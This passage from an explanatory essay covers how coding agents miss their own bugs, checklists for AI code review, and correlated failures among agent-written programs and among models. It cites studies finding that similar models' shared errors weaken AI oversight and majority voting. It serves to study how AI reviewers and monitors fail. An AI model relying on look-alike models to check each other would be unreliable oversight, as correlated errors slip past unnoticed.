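It helps to tell the reviewer what to look for. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave eleven models 212 programming tasks in which the original human solution had a bug that someone later fixed. The models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but only 14.8% without the same bug. When the researchers described the bug, the average success rate was 91.2%. Popular sets of code-review instructions didn't help, so a general request to check the code carefully may achieve little. Asking a specific question, such as whether the index and the model run use the same start-token setting, is closer to describing the bug.

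A checklist can also narrow the search. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers found silent bugs that human reviewers had missed in statistical projects. In one project, the analysis used simulated data instead of the real data. The AI reviewer without special instructions concentrated on such code errors, while those with extra guidance focused more on whether the methods were complete. Bai and colleagues had the impression that MechEvalAgent, too, found more problems without its checklist. One review with a list of known mistakes and one without would probably cover more than two reviews of the same kind.

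### Programs that fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers tried to catch errors with independently written programs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, then tested each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using agents from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs they tested, 27 never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently.

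Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Different agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Like a misread induction score, it gives a plausible number and no error message.

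A majority vote among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across twelve models, three-program votes achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

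Two agents may miss the same bugs even if they run on better models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and nobody seems to have measured how similar models' mistakes are in patching code. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors.

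In the earlier calculation, one positive result left a 59% probability that the effect was real. How far a second one raises it depends on how often the second program repeats the first one's bug:

| Second experiment | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| The same code on new prompts | 62% |
| New code that repeats an existing bug half the time | 75% |
| New code with an independent 10% chance of the bug | 89% |
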